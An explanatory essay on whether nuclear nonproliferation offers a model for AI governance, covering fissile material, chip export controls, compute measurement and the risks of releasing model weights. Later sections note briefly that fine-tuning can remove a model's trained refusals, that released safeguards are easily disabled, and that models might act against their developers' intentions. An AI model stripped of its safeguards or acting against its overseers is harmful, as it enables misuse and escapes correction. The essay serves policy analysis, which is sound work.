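# Chips, model weights and the comparison with fissile material

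## What nuclear controls act on, and what an AI model is made of

Governments use treaties, inspections and trade rules to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, an effort called nuclear nonproliferation. Most of these measures act on the uranium or plutonium that every bomb needs and that few countries can make. Writers on artificial intelligence have suggested that if the most powerful AI systems also depend on a scarce ingredient, governments could perhaps decide who builds them by controlling it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, and found that those proposing to control an input mostly focus on advanced computer chips. Others would control the finished AI model, which is a strange candidate because it is a computer file. Still others think AI has no comparable ingredient.

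### From ore to weapon material

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. A neutron splits an atomic nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and those split further nuclei. In natural uranium, the isotope that can sustain this reaction is uranium-235 (isotopes of an element differ only in how many neutrons they have). It makes up only about 0.7 per cent of uranium from the ground, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary of inspection terms. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction.

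Miners dig the ore and mills concentrate it into a powder called yellowcake, both of which are ordinary heavy industry. The next step, enrichment, is the hard one. It raises the share of uranium-235. Two isotopes of one element have almost the same chemical and physical properties, so no simple chemical process can separate them. Most modern plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium in gas form so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards. One centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant passes the gas through a great many of them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes enrichment as the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. Engineers measure the effort it takes in units of separative work.

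Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent uranium-235 counts as low-enriched, and a typical power reactor runs on 3.5 to 5 per cent. At 20 per cent or more, it counts as highly enriched. Weapons programmes usually go to 90 per cent or more, although the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that any highly enriched uranium could be used in a weapon, given enough of it and enough skill. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that an operator can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel so that they make weapon material. Inspectors therefore care about the plant as well as its output.

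Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it from uranium, and a second plant must then separate it from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Chemical separation is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the spent fuel is so radioactive that workers have to handle it remotely behind heavy shielding. Whether a country enriches uranium or produces plutonium, it needs a large industrial installation before it has material for a bomb.

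A bomb takes little fissile material. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA estimates that a state with all the necessary plants ready would need seven to ten days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into finished metal components. Starting from uranium enriched to below 20 per cent, it would need three to twelve months, most of it for further enrichment.

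The world has plenty of fissile material. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates that at the start of 2025 there were about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium that had never been in a reactor and about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. The plutonium alone amounts to about 71,000 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. Fissile material is hard to get because a few governments hold nearly all of it, and anyone else has to build an industry to produce it, find a willing supplier or steal it.

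### Why control settled on the material

In 1945 the United States had the only bombs, and some people argued that it could rely on secrecy because other countries could not reproduce the mass of technical experience behind them. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) did not rely on secrecy. Five consultants wrote it for the State Department, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They observed that competent scientists throughout the world already knew the principal findings. Dean Acheson's committee, which passed the report on to the Secretary of State, estimated roughly how much time disclosure could save another country. If the United States disclosed what other governments needed to know to discuss the plan, a country otherwise able to build a bomb in five years might do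 it as much as a year sooner. A year's delay was useful, but too short to be the basis of a lasting system.

The consultants found a better foundation in physics and geology. Their report, known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal, argues that uranium is the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction. Protection against the misuse of atomic energy would have been "vastly more difficult" if it could have been obtained from clay or iron. Rich uranium deposits also seemed to occur only under special geological conditions, which limited the areas to survey. The consultants also included thorium, a metal that cannot start a chain reaction by itself but that someone who already had uranium could use to make more explosive material.

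They did not claim that this would hold for ever. They wanted arrangements with a reasonable prospect of staying valid "for the next decade or two", and expected that adding to the list later would be easier than setting up the first controls. Eighty years later, they are still right about the physics, as every practical route to a nuclear weapon begins with uranium.

Their plan called for an international authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. The United States took a version of it, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to work that Hatz reviews, and the material stayed under national control. When governments later built an inspection system, they still focused it on nuclear material. According to Baker, they did so because acquiring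 weapon-usable material is the hardest step towards a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple, and because uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. That ease of tracking is luck and has nothing to do with the material's importance, so the decisive ingredient of another technology might be impossible to detect.

### The Nth Country Experiment

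A test from the 1960s supports the claim that design is the relatively simple part. Early in that decade, American analysts worried about the "Nth country", the next state to get the bomb. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, set out to learn how far such a country could get using only published sources.

In the spring of 1964 the laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that published the declassified papers, describes the rules. The team had to produce a credible design for a weapon that would give a small nation some influence in its foreign relations. They could read only open literature and ask for unclassified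 computing and technical help, and had to avoid all contact with secret information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the laboratory feared that a raised eyebrow might tell them they were on the right track.

The laboratory had allowed a year for the work, but it took three. The physicists ended with a design they judged credible, and Dobson said the laboratory's own expert told them it would have worked. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, a memorandum inviting State Department colleagues to hear the results, Fulton wrote that three young physicists, working part-time, had reached a workable design in about three years. The papers also estimate that the imaginary country's major expense would have been producing the plutonium. A reactor and the processing plants would cost around $60 million, and running them would take several hundred people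 and about $10 million a year.

The experiment shows that a government with a few good physicists and a library could produce a credible bomb design on paper, even if the official designs were kept secret, but not that anyone could do so. The participants were new to weapons, but James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, he suggested not. Nobody built the bomb, either, and Frank told audiences that passing on understanding is much harder than passing on blueprints. Historians of technology call what blueprints leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and from colleagues and that is hard to convey in documents.

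The United States still guarded its weapon designs. Under US law, the team's work was secret from the moment they wrote it down, and the Department of Energy blacked out most of the reports before releasing them. The National Security Archive finds that caution hard to fault, but calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to proliferation. The main nuclear controls act on that material, and secrecy about designs adds a delay.

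### The treaty, the agency and the suppliers' group

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, opened for signature in 1968. States that join without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and to accept inspection, while the treaty recognises five states that already had them as nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA carries out the inspections, called safeguards, by checking each state's declared accounts of nuclear material and looking for signs of diversion to weapons. Each state is responsible for protecting its own material from theft, and the agency has no legal authority over that protection. Trade is covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 governments that have agreed, without a treaty, on two sets of export guidelines. One covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment, and the other covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary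 uses, such as machine tools and lasers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes that the guidelines go further than the treaty, in particular by requiring restraint in transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that a government that refuses a sale tells the other members, so that the buyer cannot simply turn to one of them.

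The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has a good but imperfect record. Baker counts four states that stayed outside the treaty, or in one case left it, and developed nuclear weapons; almost every other state that had none in 1968 joined and has kept to its terms. The treaty is in poorer shape politically. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the latest conference of its members deadlocked over Iran, the third in a row to end in deadlock.

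Each government applies the group's guidelines through its export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. In the United States, the Department of Commerce handles the dual-use nuclear items, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The same department controls exports of advanced AI chips.

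### What goes into an AI model

The models discussed here are neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists their technical inputs as data, algorithms and compute, all of which require skilled people. The data is mostly text, code and images. The algorithms are the methods and source code that determine how the model learns. Compute is the processing, which engineers count in arithmetic operations, and the word also refers to the chips that supply it. An AI chip performs enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Developers of the largest models connect thousands of these chips in data centres that use large amounts of power.

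Training turns these inputs into a model. A model starts as a long list of numbers, its weights, set more or less at random. The chips run a passage of text through the model, which guesses the next word. The training program measures the error, calculates whether to raise or lower each weight slightly to reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats the process with another passage. The guesses are usually bad at first, but after trillions of words they are very good, and the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and much else that helps it predict text. Developers then usually train it further, for instance on problems whose answers a computer can check. When they finish, they save the weights in a file, which needs only a modest amount of code to run as a working model.

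Running the finished model is called inference, and for any single user it takes far less computation than training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Inference takes about 2 × *N* operations for each token the model reads or writes. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A 1,000-token answer from that model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the training run uses as much arithmetic as about thirty billion such answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users still needs a great many chips for inference because its models produce so many answers.

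Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, which adjusts its existing weights. It usually uses far fewer examples than the original training and costs a small fraction as much. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical records, and a developer might fine-tune one to refuse dangerous requests. Someone else who has the weights can remove those refusals by fine-tuning the model further.

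Many companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send it questions over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse, turn a customer away or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware, fine-tune it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Chips and the data centres around them are physical objects, and training, fine-tuning and inference all happen on chips and use electricity. Data, source code and weights are information. Sastry and colleagues call them "non-rivalrous intangible goods", meaning that one person can take a copy without leaving anyone else with less. Chips are excludable because a seller can withhold them from a particular buyer or country, but a weights file is excludable only while its holders keep it to themselves. The 100-billion-weight model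 in the example, stored at two bytes per weight, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive.

### Where the file belongs

Sastry and colleagues compare nuclear technology and AI in an appendix. They match mining uranium and then enriching it with making chips and then training a model on them. Chips correspond to uranium as the input that is hard to produce. They acknowledge in a footnote that the match is inexact. Training processes data and leaves the chip unchanged, so an individual chip is closer to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. In both versions of the comparison, the trained model corresponds to enriched uranium.

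In nuclear technology, the information is separate from the material. A bomb design is easy to copy but useless without fissile material. Enriched uranium takes years of industrial effort to produce and can't be copied, so a government that hands over 25 kilograms has 25 kilograms less. A model's weights file is as easy to copy as a bomb design, but like enriched uranium it contains the result of the expensive step, which for a model is training. Sastry and colleagues say that the release of model weights has no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation. They regard it as a serious threat to any system of control based on chips, because a person with moderate expertise could use the published file without having to train a model.

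After three years, Dobson and Selden had a bomb design but no plutonium. Someone who downloads a released model already has the product of the training run and needs chips only to run it. It is an open question whether governments should treat that file as a design, as material, or as something with no nuclear equivalent, and how much they can still achieve by controlling chips once the file is public.

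## The view that chips are AI's fissile material

Sastry and colleagues make the most detailed case for controlling chips. A diagram in their appendix compares the production of enriched uranium, from ore through yellowcake, with the production of a trained model, from raw materials through chips. Both processes are slow and expensive to set up, and people can use either product well or badly. They find the comparison encouraging because governments have kept accounts of uranium for decades and nobody has yet committed an act of nuclear terrorism. They partly credit nuclear controls for this, and suggest that governments could track chips from the factory to the data centre in much the same way.

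Controlling chips is worthwhile only if the capabilities of AI systems depend heavily on them. The computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. The computation that chips could do per dollar took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from buying more chips. Developers kept buying them because larger training runs reliably produced better models, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Each tenfold increase in computation, with a larger model and more text to match, reduces the model's error in predicting text by roughly the same percentage.

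### Four properties of computing power

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is also unusually easy to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies make the chips.

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. Buildings for such clusters can cover several football fields and need permits and a large power connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. An owner might still conceal a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Analysts also can't determine from a satellite image whether the chips in a building are training a model.

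Even after a chip is sold, whoever holds it can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Most users rent chips from cloud companies, which can turn customers away. Access to published ideas is harder to control. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

Officials can also count chips and look up how fast each one calculates, how much memory it has and how quickly it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. From those figures they can estimate how large a model the owner could train in a given time, whereas they have no such measure for a research team's talent.

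Chips compare most favourably with nuclear technology in how concentrated their supply chain is. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It needs machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, which took decades to develop and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. By contrast, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. For some steps in chipmaking, a government trying to stop a sale has to persuade only one firm, rather than the dozens in several countries it may have to persuade for machine tools.

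Sastry and colleagues score the ingredients of AI on four properties and rate compute high on all of them. They rate a finished model low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability, which is why they would act before training rather than after.

### Proposals built on the comparison

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They aim these controls at terrorists and small pariah states. To deter great powers, they rely on threats to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects.

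Under the scheme proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, a seller would need a licence naming the chips and the recipient. Officials would visit data centres to check the chips against the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits, as they do at nuclear sites. Owners would have to prove that they had destroyed worn-out chips. The scheme would be judged by how many high-end chips are in unknown locations.

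They would also have the chips report where they are. Computers at known places send a chip a challenge, and the chip sends back a reply that only it can produce. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be, and several such measurements locate it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. A chip found in the wrong country could then shut down. Uranium can't report its location or disable itself, so in this respect chips might be easier to control.

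In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a treaty based on the comparison, which he calls a Secure Chips Agreement. The NPT bars its members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Belfield's agreement would similarly restrict exports of large quantities of the most advanced chips. A new International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether states met them, and a state that failed the check could not import the chips until it complied.

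Belfield would build the agreement in four phases. The first is a registry of chips, which could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second adds records of who is responsible for each chip, backed by random audits, so that the last recorded holder answers for one that goes missing. In the third, manufacturers would add security features to the chips, including some that stop a chip working unless it regularly receives fresh permission. Members would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the fourth phase. Belfield thinks this is feasible because the essential suppliers are in the United States and four of its allies or partners, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

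Belfield overstates slightly when he calls this supply chain more concentrated than the one for fissile material. His count of 6 to 59 manufacturers covers dual-use equipment, not uranium enrichment. He openly acknowledges that the agreement could cause political problems. Governments might resent being divided into states that may have the chips and states that may not, as many resent the NPT's division. China might see the agreement as another hostile act, although Belfield points out that it would offer China a way to regain access to the chips, which the export controls of the time did not.

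In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an agreement that offers countries more in return. The title recalls "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed sharing the civilian benefits of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, especially with poorer countries, and stop outsiders from undercutting the agreement. The agreement would depend on the power to refuse countries chips and data centres, as O'Keefe says the regulation of atomic energy depends on control of highly enriched uranium. He warns that a country might accept chips and model weights as its share of the benefits, then leave the agreement and keep them.

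Belfield and O'Keefe are both Sastry's co-authors. Their proposals develop one line of argument and should not be counted as the conclusions of three separate groups.

The best-known and bluntest version of the comparison came from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In January 2026, when the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he was asked about the plan at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they had fewer chips. But Nvidia, which would lose the sales, is a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) points out, so Amodei has commercial reasons both to oppose the sales and to support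 them.

The remark is a poor literal comparison, because a bomb is a finished weapon, while someone who buys H200s still has to build a data centre and train or obtain a model. Amodei gives a better argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and believes that China is several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity. He also expects the decisive period in AI development to fall within those years. If he is right about both the lag and the timing, a delay of a few years would matter a great deal, even if China eventually made all the chips it wanted.

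### How closely capability follows compute

All of these proposals assume that someone without many chips can't have a very capable model. In support, Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 papers for a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. They compare this relationship to the way the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield.

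A correlation that high means that, among the models compared, those trained with more compute nearly always did better. It doesn't show how much compute a particular ability requires, which is the figure a control system needs. Physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb, and good design can reduce the amount used somewhat, but never to almost nothing. The compute needed for a given AI result, however, keeps falling as researchers find better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 3 × 10²⁴ in two. Performance could still correlate closely with compute among models released in any one year, even as the compute needed for a given result fell from year to year.

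Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability. Two years earlier, Belfield had described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold above which governments would examine a model more closely, and he expected it to rise. A rule fixed at that level would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026. Belfield did warn that his proposals would lose much of their motivation if algorithms improved significantly.

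Chips have a good defence here, which is that researchers need them to find the better algorithms. A team tests its ideas by training models, and a team with few chips can test few ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under the formula, a company that lost half its research chips but kept its researchers, human and AI, would progress about 27 per cent more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reach a stronger conclusion in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, the length of task that AI systems can complete grows in proportion to the growth in compute. This result depends partly on their assumption that software cannot keep accelerating its own improvement without more chips, which is one of the points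 in dispute. Kaplan emphasises algorithms but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

This defence holds much better for the companies at the front than for those behind them. A developer needs many chips to discover a better training method, but a competitor who learns of the method can use it without repeating the experiments. Scarce chips therefore limit who can advance the frontier more than they limit who can later reach a level that somebody else has already reached.

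### If a chip is a centrifuge

Writers who compare chips with nuclear technology liken them to different parts of it. Sastry and colleagues match chips with yellowcake in a diagram, Hendrycks and O'Keefe compare them to enriched uranium, and Amodei compares them to the bomb itself. Sastry and colleagues also liken a chip to a centrifuge in a footnote, and that comparison describes what a chip does better than the others.

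A chip, like a centrifuge, can be used again when a run ends. The output of either depends on how many machines there are and how long they run. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 20,000 chips would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little under five months, and 5,000 chips would take about nineteen. Nuclear analysts make a similar calculation when they estimate "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Control of enrichment capacity is a central part of nonproliferation, so comparing chips to centrifuges still treats them as important, but it changes what a government can expect from controlling them.

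Nuclear controls cover both uranium and the machines that process it. In AI training, the counterpart of uranium is data, and many people already have copies of much of it. Controls on chips would therefore have to do alone what nuclear controls do by covering both material and machines.

Chip inspectors would also lack one of nuclear inspectors' best tools, radiation detection. Detectors can find nuclear material at a border, and inspectors can measure what a container holds without taking the owner's word for it. Sastry and colleagues concede that chips emit no radiation and that nuclear monitoring methods would not work on them. A chip crosses a border like any other small electronic part, and a registry contains only what holders report unless someone checks.

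Chips do use electricity and give off heat when they run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that power measurements can already reveal a large cluster, but cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation. Software that also looks at network traffic and at how heavily the chips are being used has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. The data centre operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tried the software on an operator who disguises the work. A meter built into the chip would be more direct, but Ansari cites an estimate that it would take between eighteen months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to matter. Ansari doesn't think such devices have to be impossible to defeat. IAEA seals can be defeated too, and they are useful because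 breaking one leaves evidence.

A harder problem is that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, which O'Keefe calls the most glaring weakness of his own comparison. Governments can refuse highly enriched uranium to nearly everyone without doing much harm, but a country refused advanced chips loses medical research and office software along with anything dangerous. Belfield replies that the controls would affect only about one chip in 400,000. That protects people who own phones and laptops, but it is less reassuring to a country that wants its own AI industry, because it would need the controlled chips.

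In one respect, chips give a government more control than centrifuges do. A finished bomb no longer needs centrifuges, but a trained model still needs chips to run. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a large model might need a few dozen chips, while a service with many users needs thousands. Someone with the model but too few chips could not run it on a large scale.

But a ban on centrifuges doesn't remove the large stocks of uranium that governments have already enriched. A ban on chip sales likewise wouldn't remove the models already trained or the chips already delivered. Belfield answers that advanced chips are hard to stockpile. New generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying, which gives sellers repeated chances to refuse. Highly enriched uranium, by contrast, stays usable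 for far longer than any government needs.

His answer works well when the buyer is a state trying to build the best models in the world. It works poorly for the terrorists whom Hendrycks and colleagues most want to stop, because terrorists don't need the best models and would not train a large one themselves. They would need only a dangerous model that someone else had trained and enough chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and want governments to agree not to allow the release of weights for models as capable as expert virologists.

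## The view that released weights are like material already enriched

Even if governments licensed every advanced AI chip and approved every large training run, an approved developer could publish its model, and anyone could then download it without buying the chips or asking for permission. The argument for treating released weights like enriched uranium starts from this possibility. Training is the scarce, costly and visible stage of making a model, and the weights are its product. Someone who downloads the weights skips that stage and avoids any controls on it.

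The nuclear counterpart is a state that gets highly enriched uranium metal from abroad. Limits on its centrifuges would no longer matter much, because someone else has already enriched the uranium.

A downloader can skip most of the training even if the published model is not quite the one they want. Adapting it costs far less than training a new one, and the US telecommunications agency NTIA expected in 2024 that the difference in cost would grow. Some techniques, such as merging several models into one, don't need new data. How much work the published weights save depends on what the downloader wants to do.

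### A concession from supporters of chip controls

Sastry and colleagues come close to this argument when they match the trained model with enriched uranium, but they don't describe publishing weights as handing out enriched uranium. They find no nuclear parallel for publishing weights because leaked nuclear information does much less damage than leaked weights.

The historical studies they cite show that having a bomb design is often not enough to build a weapon, so a leaked design does not seriously undermine nonproliferation. But published weights would undermine a system based on chips, because someone who only runs a model doesn't need the many chips the system was meant to withhold.

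Sastry and colleagues conclude that developers need strong cybersecurity, because a thief can spread a model's weights as widely as a developer who publishes them. They also want governments to act before powerful weights become widely available. Nuclear governance developed over decades, mostly in response to crises, and they don't want AI governance to repeat its setbacks.

They also argue that chips should be controlled because weights are hard to control. Regulators can't reliably find every copy of a model, and the criminals or hostile states that might steal one would not worry much about legal penalties. Some harms could also spread without the model, for instance if someone used it to design a pathogen and then shared the design. Governments therefore have to regulate development as well as use, and chips are the easiest input to track. This is a good reason to watch who trains large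 models, but it doesn't solve the problem in the opening example, where the developer had permission to train.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, compares weights with the finished weapon rather than with enriched material. He said in The Logic's *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* that open-sourcing big models is "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops. That overstates what a downloader gets, because a model does nothing until someone runs it and puts its output to use. In an interview for the Nobel Prize website, *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he calls releasing the weights of large models "crazy", on the grounds that people can fine-tune them and AI will soon make it relatively easy to design something like Covid.

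Yet Hinton doesn't think nuclear disarmament is a good model for controlling AI. In One Decision's podcast interview *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he says that AI has so many good uses that nobody will stop developing it, and that no country would give others the access to its servers that monitoring would require.

### Amodei's position on open weights

On 27 July 2026, Anthropic published *Our position on open-weights models*, in which Dario Amodei set out his view of released weights and replied to critics. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and many technology companies had signed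 a letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign it, and critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its business of selling access to closed models.

He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Publishing model weights has little effect on that danger, since a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services.

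His secondary concern is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems and act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk than closed ones, because safeguards and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. But he argues that banning American companies from using open-weight models would not reduce these risks, since those companies are unlikely to be the attackers.

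Amodei supports three other measures. He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He also wants it to act against industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier despite the chip shortage. The third measure, and the only one that deals directly with a model about to be published, is mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

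The industry letter argued that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic. He says defending against it would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence. He presents this as a concern to be tested, and does not claim that current models can do it.

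Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives some of the reasons to be less worried. Most bioterrorists are bad at killing people, and the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. According to the essay, AI will probably make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An early AI-assisted anthrax attack might therefore kill two people instead of one, and the government would panic and ban everything.

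By then, though, people would already have copies of the published models. The ban would still work well if models improved in small steps and attackers used each one promptly, because the copies in circulation would be only slightly dangerous. If attackers took a year to learn how to use a model, far more capable ones could be on people's hard drives before the first small attack. Anthrax is also a poor guide to the threat Amodei has in mind, a virus that spreads from person to person.

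### Where the likeness fails

A state can share only as much enriched uranium as it has, but a developer who publishes a model supplies everyone at once and keeps the original. One release can therefore undo the restraint of every other developer. If ten developers could each train the same dangerous model, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping it private, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 35 per cent.

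Free copying also has a benefit, because the people who have to defend against a public model's misuse can download it too. Uranium given to one state, by contrast, gives it an advantage over its neighbours. Access to the model could help defenders a lot with software, where they can use it to find and repair flaws. It would help much less in biology if Amodei is right that defences there take a long time.

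A bomb uses up its fissile material, so the size of a state's stock limits how many bombs it can build. Running a model does not use up its weights, but each answer takes more chip time and electricity. Hardware can therefore limit how widely someone uses a released model, even though no one can ration the model itself.

Inspectors have little to look for, either. Weights give off no radiation, and people can send them abroad over the internet without going through a port. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single copy runs on a relatively small amount of computing power, which makes the computers running it extremely hard to find.

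Governments can also reverse enrichment. After the Cold War, Russia diluted highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads, and American power stations bought the diluted uranium as fuel. Open-weight models, however, come with "no undo button", according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). A developer can forbid certain uses in the licence, but Meta's models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes despite such a ban.

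Safeguards released with the weights don't solve this. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) judges that users can trivially disable external safeguards released alongside a model, though these still help prevent accidents and misuse by unsophisticated people. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals trained into the model. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change.

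Weights are harder to control than uranium in all these respects, but they also have far more peaceful uses, which weakens the case for controlling them. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that researchers and businesses like open models because they can run them on their own machines, adapt them and usually pay less. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change says there that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power. A general ban would take these benefits from many people to stop a few attackers.

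A ban on all released weights would cover very different models. Özcan and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish their models, and found that some were about 400 times larger than others. Banning them all would be like applying the rules for weapon material to reactor fuel. Inspectors can distinguish those two by measuring the share of uranium-235, but no single measurement shows how dangerous a model is, so testers have to look for each dangerous ability separately. Low-enriched uranium also stays low-enriched unless someone enriches it further, whereas a model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may comply after a little fine-tuning. A useful test would therefore include attempts to remove the refusals.

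The comparison also depends on the kind of attack. Fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, but a model may not be the hardest part of a biological attack, which still requires materials, equipment and some laboratory skill. Cyberattacks fit the comparison better because software can carry out much more of the attack. In September 2026 Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor*.

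### Acting before release

Governments can control dangerous weights, if at all, only before anyone publishes them. Chip controls help determine who can train a powerful model, but somebody must also be able to stop a developer from publishing a model that fails its tests. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export law can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once they publish.

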